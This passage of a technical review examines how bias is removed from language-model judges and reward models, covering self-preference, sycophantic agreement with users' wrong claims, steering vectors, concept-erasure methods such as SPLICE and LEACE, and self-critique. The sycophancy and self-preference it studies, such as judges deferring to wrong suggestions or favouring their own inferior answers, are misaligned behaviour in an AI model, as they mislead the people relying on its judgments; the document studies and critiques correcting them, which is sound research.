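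In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed separate directions for agreement with wrong claims and agreement with right ones. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.99, but nearly perpendicular by layer 25, at 0.07. Steering along either direction changed that kind of agreement and had little effect on the other. From layer 30 onward, the directions partly converged again. If reward models behave in the same way, the final layer, where Fein and colleagues made their edit, is a poor place to separate the two. It might work better to use a middle layer and remove a direction that contrasts agreement with wrong claims and agreement with right ones.

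However, Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim. The help rate is measured on questions the reward model gets wrong without a suggestion, where it probably can't tell a right suggestion from a wrong one. On those questions, an edit that stops the model from deferring to wrong suggestions would also stop it from benefiting from right ones. At best, an edit could stop the model from abandoning answers it knows while still letting it defer when it doesn't know.

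## Removing self-preference from model judges

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to remove because the judge's answer may be the better one. Xu, Li and colleagues could isolate the effect of claimed authorship by changing only a label, but a judge's own answer differs from the competing answer in wording, content and often quality.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

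To tell bias from sound judgment, researchers compare the judge's vote with a reference verdict from outside. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Reference prefers the judge's answer | Reference prefers the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge votes for its own answer | Legitimate self-preference | Illegitimate self-preference |
| Judge votes for the rival's answer | Undervalued own answer | Agreement that the rival is better |

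An ideal edit would reverse the illegitimate votes and leave the legitimate ones and the agreements alone.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks with checkable answers (mathematics, programming and MMLU). In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU.

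Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly for good reason. The 96.6% figure is weak evidence for this because it depends on how often the model is right. A model with the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs could vote for itself every time without reading either answer, and 95% of its votes would be legitimate. Its judging accuracy would also be 95%, so the correlation of 0.71 to 0.90 that the paper found between solving problems and judging them partly follows from how the test is set up. The rate at which judges choose their own wrong answers doesn't have this flaw, and it tended to rise with ability.

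When a strong judge votes for itself, legitimate votes can far outnumber illegitimate ones. If an edit reversed every vote that Qwen2.5-72B cast for itself in mathematics, it would correct about 3 votes for every 97 it made wrong.

### Steering Llama away from its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference from Llama-3.1-8B. Llama and GPT-3.5, a model of similar ability at this task, each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama judged which summary was better. The reference verdict was the majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following a method from *Beyond the Surface*. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the order affected the verdict. They used one version of the prompt that revealed who had written each summary and another that did not.

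They built steering vectors in two ways. The contrastive vector is the average activation when the judge's vote was unbiased minus the average when it was illegitimate. For the optimised vector, they used gradient descent to find an addition to the activations that made the judge vote for the rival. They trained it on examples where the judge had been most confident in its own inferior summary. Both methods contrast votes, whereas most of the bias directions in earlier sections contrast answers with and without a cue.

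The researchers compared the vectors with a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference and with direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on preferred and rejected verdicts. The table gives the paper's figures for the share of votes that each method reversed.

| Method | Illegitimate self-preference | Agreement that the rival is better | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
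| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Preference fine-tuning | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship shown | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 23% | 87% |

The prompting row is implausible as labelled, because it would mean that the warning reversed every vote the judge had rightly cast for itself and none that it had wrongly cast for itself. The paper elsewhere defines stability as the share of correct votes that a method preserves, so the row's last two figures are probably the shares of votes kept, not reversed. In that case, the warning changed none of the judge's votes for itself and 12% of its correct votes for the rival. This would fit *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), in which instructions to be neutral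 and unbiased had no effect in five of six studies. The row for the optimised vector with authorship shown probably has the same labelling problem. If so, the vector reversed 23%, 17% and 22% of the votes in the three groups, a weak effect on each.

The labels on the contrastive rows make sense and match the paper's text. If the three groups were equally large, the contrastive vector with authorship hidden would make 110 correct votes wrong for every 97 wrong votes it corrected, while fine-tuning would make 19 wrong for every 49 it corrected. But the researchers fine-tuned the judge on all the examples in the three groups, so part of fine-tuning's advantage may come from memorised verdicts.

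### A threshold shift or several directions

The contrastive vector might simply shift the judge's threshold, making it less likely to choose its own summary regardless of quality. An earlier ablation, described in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), had a similar effect. After a direction for self-recognition was projected out, the probability that the model answered that it had written a text fell from about 50% to under 30%, both for its own texts and for others.

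A threshold shift would explain why both legitimate and illegitimate votes changed, but not why 20 to 23% of the correct votes for the rival became votes for the judge's own summary. A higher bar for its own summary should never have that effect. Random variation between runs could account for some of these changes, but not for the overall pattern. With authorship hidden, the steered judge chose its own summary in 23% of the pairs where it had correctly preferred the rival's, but in only 13% of those where it had rightly preferred its own and 3% of those where it had wrongly preferred its own. The reversal would be even larger if the agreement column also showed votes kept.

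The edit therefore probably also damaged the judge's ability to tell better summaries from worse ones. Suppose the unedited judge chose its own summary in 90% of the pairs where that summary was better and 50% of those where it was worse, a d′ of 1.28. Suppose also that steering changed the judge's wrong votes for the rival at the same rate as its correct ones. At the reported rates, the steered judge would then choose its own summary in about 14% of the pairs where it was better and 13% of those where it was worse, a d′ close to zero.

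Barzdukas and colleagues' vector for steering against illegitimate self-preference reversed 87 to 93% of the legitimate votes, which suggests that it overlaps heavily with whatever produces them. The researchers propose that self-preference may span several directions or be nonlinear, perhaps with illegitimate self-preference along one direction and the other two outcomes encoded separately. But if legitimate self-preference had its own direction, the steering should have left most legitimate votes alone. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that right and wrong agreement could be separated in this way in the middle layers of a chat model.

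Some evidence that self-preference has several sources comes from editing text rather than activations. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it increased again when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly. Judges may therefore respond to the content of their own answers as well as the style.

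A vector can also encode the words the judge uses to vote. In a related post on the same judge, *manipulating self preference in llms*, Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues first removed the part of each vector that overlapped with answer words such as "A" and "B". Their best vector moved about 85% of the votes for GPT-3.5 to Llama, but only about 26% of the biased votes from Llama to GPT-3.5. They used a different layer and strength, so the comparison with the later 97% result is only suggestive.

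To separate these explanations, researchers would need the judge's probability of choosing its own summary on every pair, including those where it undervalued itself, before and after steering at several strengths. If steering only shifts the judge's threshold, the AUC would stay the same, and subtracting a constant from the judge's log-odds of choosing itself would have the same effect as the vector. If there are several directions, vectors fitted separately to legitimate and illegitimate votes should point in different directions, and each should mainly affect the kind of vote it was fitted to. These tests would also need random-direction controls.

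### Reference labels and order effects

The reference labels in *Breaking the Mirror* are least reliable for the votes that the edit is meant to correct. Human evaluators agreed with the three reference models on 90.5% of the agreement pairs and 84.7% of the legitimate pairs, but only 43.8% of the illegitimate pairs. If the evaluators always picked a winner, they sided with Llama on the other 56.2% of the illegitimate pairs, and reversing 97% of Llama's votes on those pairs would lower its accuracy there, measured against human verdicts, from 56% to about 44%.

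The low agreement results partly from how the researchers formed the group. It contains the pairs where Llama voted for itself and the reference models disagreed, so the reference models' mistakes are concentrated there. A panel can be right on 80% of all pairs and still be wrong on most of the pairs it labels as biased.

Order effects are another problem, and Barzdukas and colleagues call them a major confounder for the contrastive vectors. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large these effects can be in the same judge, Llama-3.1-8B. When the model compared equally good answers from two other models, it chose a given answer in both orders only 8% of the time. The other answer could win just as often, so order apparently decided about 84% of these comparisons. Discarding order-sensitive pairs makes the remaining votes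 easier to interpret, but the vector's effect on close comparisons remains unknown. The vector experiment also covers only one judge and one task.

### How much self-preference survives a control

Five of the six researchers behind *Breaking the Mirror* later helped write *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), which questions how the field measures self-preference. The paper points out that illegitimate votes come from questions the judge answered badly. The judge may also be bad at judging answers to those questions, whoever wrote them.

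To control for this, they replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, and kept the competing answer the same. If the judge favours its own work, it should vote for its own bad answer more often than for the other model's. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Average probability of voting for its own bad answer | Difference from another model's bad answer, in points |
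|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 29.6% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Translation | 42.4% | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Truthfulness | 37.6% | +9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | News summaries | 50.0% | −19.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the original findings remained statistically significant. Some judges, especially the larger Qwen models, still showed real self-preference. On news summaries from the dataset that Barzdukas and colleagues used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both about 20 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'. The researchers did not test Llama as a judge on that dataset.

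Excluding models from the judge's own family barely changed the results, and restricting the comparison to answers with the same mistake led to the same conclusions. These checks address the concern that the control could hide real bias, since a judge might favour other models' answers that resemble its own.

The control also weakens the case for one proposed remedy, having judges reason in writing before they vote. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to increase in the Qwen models.

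Yang and colleagues used a different control, pairs of answers that two reference models had scored almost equally. They showed each pair to a judge in both orders and measured how often it chose its own answer both times. The baseline was how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. Of 20 judges, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no preference. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answer both times in only 2% of cases, compared with a baseline of 8%. Yet in the post by Nguyen and colleagues, the same model preferred its own news summaries to GPT-3.5's 77.5% of the time. The tasks differ, but the gap shows that a judge may not have a bias to remove even if it often votes for itself.

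### Fitting a direction to a mismeasured bias

If most illegitimate votes are ordinary mistakes, a vector fitted to them will mostly encode something other than self-preference. The difference of means will include whatever distinguishes hard comparisons from easy ones, such as how similar the summaries are or how uncertain the judge is. Roytburg and colleagues found that, on hard questions, a judge's uncertainty when judging its own bad answer had a correlation of 0.85 with its uncertainty when judging another model's bad answer. They warn that current interventions may act on this noise instead of on self-preference.

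A developer should therefore run the control before fitting a vector, and use only examples from tasks where the judge votes for its own bad answers more often than for other models' bad answers. The same control can test the finished vector. If steering reverses votes for other models' bad answers as often as votes for the judge's own, the vector is changing how the judge compares answers in general.

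## Methods that remove the bias and keep the signal

The edits described so far specify what to delete but not what to keep. Some newer methods add a condition that protects the legitimate signal, or apply the edit only to inputs that need it. Others do not change the activations and instead correct the judge through its training, scores or instructions.

### SPLICE

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, an extension of LEACE that also needs labels for the task, such as human ratings of quality. Let Σxz be the covariance of the activations with the cue and Σxy their covariance with the task label. The edit matrix P has to satisfy two constraints:

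PΣxz = 0

PΣxy = Σxy

The first erases the cue, as in LEACE, and the second leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. Of all the matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that moves activations least. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activations.
2. Find the directions that covary with the cue and those that covary with the task label.
3. Write each whitened activation as the sum of a cue part, a task part and a remainder perpendicular to both, then drop the cue part.
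4. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

As a formula,

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

where W is the whitening matrix and W⁺ reverses it. The columns of U span everything perpendicular to the cue directions, and those of V span the task directions and the remainder. The projection is oblique, meaning that it removes the cue part at a slant, because the cue and task directions need not be perpendicular. If they are perpendicular after whitening, SPLICE and LEACE are the same.

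SPLICE has no solution if the same direction carries both the cue and the task. For example, if every long answer in the sample is good and every short one is poor, P would have to both delete and keep the same vector. Quality labels from raters who favour long answers bring the data closer to this case. If the directions overlap only partly, a solution exists, but it has to stretch the activations, as the earlier overlap bound implies.

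Keeping the covariance with quality doesn't guarantee that the judge stays accurate. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, quality q and length l, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. A frozen head uses q as the score, so the unedited judge is perfect. After LEACE the score is q − 0.6l, and after SPLICE it is (q − 0.6l)/0.64.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Score before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
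|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, longer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Worse, shorter | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.72 |

After either edit, the worse answer scores higher than the better one, and the correlation between score and quality falls from 1 to 0.8. SPLICE keeps the covariance between them at 1 only by spreading the scores out. With more dimensions, the two methods can rank answers differently, and SPLICE may then do better.

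### When the choice of projection matters

The paper's second theorem proves the earlier point about retraining. All projections that erase the same subspace lead to identical predictions if the developer then retrains a linear readout without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and the training loss has a unique minimum. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of edited activations into the other, and the retrained weights can compensate for that map. In the example above, a retrained head could multiply LEACE's output by 1.56 and match SPLICE exactly.

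The choice of method can matter when the readout is regularised or frozen. Regularisation penalises the large weights needed to read a signal that the edit has made faint. If the readout is frozen, as in most judges, its weights can't adapt to the edit at all.

The researchers tested the first case by training BERT to recognise professors from their biographies. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training data, and tested on biographies where the two were unrelated. In the most skewed data, where the professor label matched the male label 90% of the time, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps all of it by design. After regularised retraining, SPLICE was more accurate than both, overall and on the group each method classified least accurately, and its lead grew with the correlation.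 This lead disappeared when the researchers made the regularisation penalty very small, as the theorem predicts.

On the full dataset of 28 professions, where the link with gender is weaker, SPLICE had almost no advantage over LEACE even with a frozen readout:

| Edit | Accuracy | Gap in recognition between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 14.2 points |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 points |
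| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 points |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 points |

All three edits left most of the gap in place, since linear guardedness need not hold within each profession.

### Stereotypes and facts about gender

A second experiment left the readout frozen and tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual information about gender. The researchers gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). A regression then estimated the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when either score rises by one unit, where a factor of 1 means no effect.

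All three methods reduced the stereotype value from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88. They differed in their effect on the factual value:

| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model. But in the two Llama 2 models the effect rose above its original value, and it is doubtful that this counts as preservation. The rise looks larger in the table than it does on the logarithmic scale used in the regression, where it is 16% for Llama 2 7B. Even so, the model relies more on factual gender than it did before the edit. This can happen because SPLICE keeps the covariance between the activations and the factual score constant, but not necessarily the score's effect on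 the output.

In the worked example, SPLICE similarly raised the weight on quality from 1 to 1.56 and made the weight on length negative, yet the score tracked quality less well. In the Llama models, stereotype values below 1 mean that a stereotypically male profession now makes "he" slightly less likely. This would happen if the two scores were positively correlated in the fitting data, as they probably were. So a larger weight on quality is not enough to show that a judge's signal survived.

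The effect also varied with the number of edited layers. In Llama 2 7B, the factual value was 37.94 with SPLICE applied to the last three layers, 15.09 with the last five and 78.17 with the last nine.

The researchers also tested SPLICE on WinoBias, which measures whether a model can tell which of two people a pronoun refers to, including when the answer contradicts a stereotype. At the last layer, SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE or SAL in two of three Llama models. But in Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell as the researchers extended the edits to more of the layers below. They suspect this is because the task label covers 40 professions, so SPLICE has to hold many directions fixed. It does this even when it requires a large edit, which can badly distort the activations. A middle layer's covariance with the label may also differ from what later layers use.

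### Editing only the inputs that need it

Editing only some answers can't damage the judge's scores for the rest. If 10% of answers carry a note about their author and the developer edits only those, 81% of randomly formed pairs contain no edited answer, and the judge's verdicts on those pairs stay the same.

Edited answers must still be comparable with unedited ones. Suppose answers with the note average 14 along the bias direction and answers without it average 10. Setting the component to zero only for answers with the note would replace a gap of 4 with a gap of 10 in the opposite direction. Subtracting the whole mean difference from those answers closes the gap and keeps the differences among them. This works like EleutherAI's label-based edit, so it achieves linear guardedness if the developer can detect the note perfectly.

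Conditional methods often give up linear guardedness. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* lists conditional bias suppression, which Bareeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, among the methods that do so to keep more task information. A condition can also select the wrong inputs, as when Herbster and colleagues' target steering selected neutral exam questions.

Length is a poor fit for conditional editing because every answer has a length. A rule that edits answers over 300 words would treat answers of 299 and 301 words differently, and writers or models in training could exploit the boundary.

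### Nonlinear erasure

Like other linear edits, SPLICE can leave nonlinear traces of the cue. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) describes a method designed to remove these as well. The method trains an encoder that compresses an activation h into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds h from the code and the value of the cue. Because the decoder receives the cue separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes statistical dependence between the code and the cue. Training requires cue labels but no task labels.

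If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the cue, the code keeps as much information about the activation as any cue-free code can. But the proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the cue, and quality may not be independent of length.

On biographies, the method reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from BERT's activations to 54.7%, close to the 53.7% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.5% to 72.3%. At a slightly weaker setting, gender accuracy was about 56% and profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with a profession accuracy of 56 to 61% for the best earlier nonlinear method.

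A frozen judge can't read the 512-number code, so the edit has to turn it back into an activation. The developer can decode every answer with the same neutral cue value c′, which replaces h with d(e(h), c′), where e is the encoder and d the decoder. The researchers tested this kind of replacement on Llama-2-7B, changing the gender in biographies. They then trained new classifiers to recover the original gender and the profession from the edited activations:

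| Edit | Accuracy, original gender | Accuracy, profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Mean matching | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Steering by addition | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Replacement | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Replacement was the only method that removed much of the information about the original gender, and it lowered accuracy on profession by 6.7 points. The two simpler methods made the original gender easier to detect, probably because they shift the two groups differently.

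Much of the harm from replacement comes from imperfect reconstruction. A residual version keeps the original activation and adds only the change that the decoder attributes to the cue:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

Here c is the original cue value and β sets the strength. At β = 1, accuracy on profession was 56.1%, almost the same as without an edit. The generated text also stayed fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly the unedited model predicts the text, was 2.46, compared with 2.28 with no edit and 8.97 for replacement.

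The researchers don't report how much of the original gender the residual version removes, so it may do little damage because it erases less. At β = 1 it equals the replacement plus the reconstruction error, so any trace of gender in that error stays in the activation.

Frozen profession classifiers are closer to a frozen judge. On them, the nonlinear method, replacement, had little advantage over mean matching, which moves one group's average activation onto the other's. When the researchers converted biographies from female to male, both methods gave 78.2% profession accuracy on BERT, and mean matching was about half a point more accurate on DeepSeek and LLaMA. Replacement reduced the gap between men and women by only 0.3 to 0.5 points more than mean matching did.

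### Building the correction into a reward model

A developer who can retrain the reward model can try to keep the bias out from the start. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder that splits its code into a part that depends on the cue and a part that doesn't. They then train the reward model on only the second part. The method requires preference pairs and a label for the cue.

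They also prove that, under certain conditions, the method can work without cue labels if several people rate the answers. Every rater must care about all the legitimate features, and no irrelevant feature may influence every rater. Length bias could easily violate the second condition. The experiments all use cue labels, so they don't test this version of the method.

In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." usually marked the correct answer in training but did so less often in testing. The worst accuracy across test conditions was 63% for the new method and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second experiment, where a product's colour or size predicted whether a review was positive, the figures were 60% and 31%. The new method is clearly more robust, but guessing would give about 50%. The weak base models, BERT and GPT-2, may explain part of the low accuracy, since in the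 first experiment the method stayed within 5 points of a reward model trained without the misleading phrase. Some bias also remained in the second experiment, averaging 0.15 on a measure where zero means no bias, compared with 0.42 for a reward model trained on the whole code.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual architecture and adds a penalty to the training loss. A small classifier learns to predict which of two answers has the cue, for example which is longer, from the difference between their activations. The penalty trains the reward model to make this prediction harder. The method needs preference pairs and a cue label for each pair, which requires no manual annotation when the cue is length.

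The penalty lowered the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468. Part of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, if longer answers in the test set are better. The penalty worked much better on bold type. An ordinary reward model trained on slightly contaminated data preferred the bold version of an answer 89% of the time, and the penalty reduced this to 51.2%, close to the ideal 50%.

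For sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the training pairs. They tested on unaltered pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer. The table shows the results when 40% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

| Where the phrase usually was in training | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered pairs | Accuracy, phrase on worse answer |
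|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | Ordinary | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| Better answer | With penalty | 87.4% | 88.6% |
| Worse answer | Ordinary | 86.0% | 88.9% |
| Worse answer | With penalty | 87.4% | 93.9% |

The penalty raised accuracy in all four comparisons, but it didn't remove the phrase's effect on the reward model. When the phrase had usually marked the worse answer, the penalised model was 6.5 points more accurate with the phrase than without it, compared with 2.9 points for the ordinary model. The penalised model apparently still used the phrase as a sign of a bad answer, much as the judges trained for JudgeBiasBench seemed to overcorrect.

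Language models trained with the length-penalised reward model also improved. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. However, about three quarters of that gain came from one trivia benchmark, and accuracy on a reading test fell by 4.5 points. These results are therefore only indirect evidence that the reward model judges better.

### Correcting a judge's favourite numbers

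Some judges favour particular scores whatever they are grading. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this by asking the judge for random numbers. If it picks a number y with probability P(y) when a fair choice would give U(y), the correction is

B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

The method adds λB(y) to the judge's internal score for the number y before the judge grades an answer. For example, if a judge picks 3 half as often as it should, λ = 1 doubles the odds of 3 relative to a number it picks at the fair rate. The final grade is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their corrected probabilities. Choosing λ requires answers with human scores, and the researchers used between 208 and 1,500 of them.

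The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for five open models. In this version, the request for random numbers came after the grading instructions.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 |
| Helpfulness of answers | 0.130 | 0.138 |

Most of the improvement on sentence similarity came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470. On helpfulness, the task most like ordinary judging, the method barely helped. Most of the judges gave too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, but they showed little preference for 3 when picking a number at random, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

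The strength, λ, was also hard to choose. When Asato and colleagues raised the upper limit on λ from 1 to 10, the average correlation on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the labelled set did not always work on new answers. They suggest setting λ to zero for answers the judge already grades well, which would make the score editing conditional. A developer would need a way to recognise those answers without human labels.

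The correction doesn't reduce biases based on cues such as length and claimed authorship. It adds the same values for every answer, so it can't adjust for a cue that only some answers contain.

### Asking the judge to check itself

Self-critique needs neither access to activations nor labelled examples. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, have a judge give a verdict, look for signs of a named bias in that verdict, and then decide again. They compare this with putting a warning about the bias in the original prompt. The table gives some of their results. The position row shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and the other rows show accuracy.

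| Judge | Bias | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Verbosity | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Fabricated citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Verbosity | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fabricated citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Position | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |

Self-critique improved 20 of 21 results across three judges and seven biases, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b. Naming the bias mattered most for verbosity. A general request to look for any bias raised Claude's accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%.

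Fabricated citations remained a problem for all three judges. Claude initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. Self-critique corrected 28 of these, and the warning corrected 62. In a typical critique, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still judged the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning worked better because it came before the verdict and told the judge to discount citations.

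These results show that the judges resist misleading cues, but not that they keep their general accuracy. In Yin and colleagues' three benchmarks, for citations, confidence and formatting, the cue always favours the wrong answer. A judge that penalised every citation would score well on the citation benchmark, even if it also began to reject good answers with real sources. Zhao, Wang and Chen's strict instructions to ignore citations had a similar side effect.
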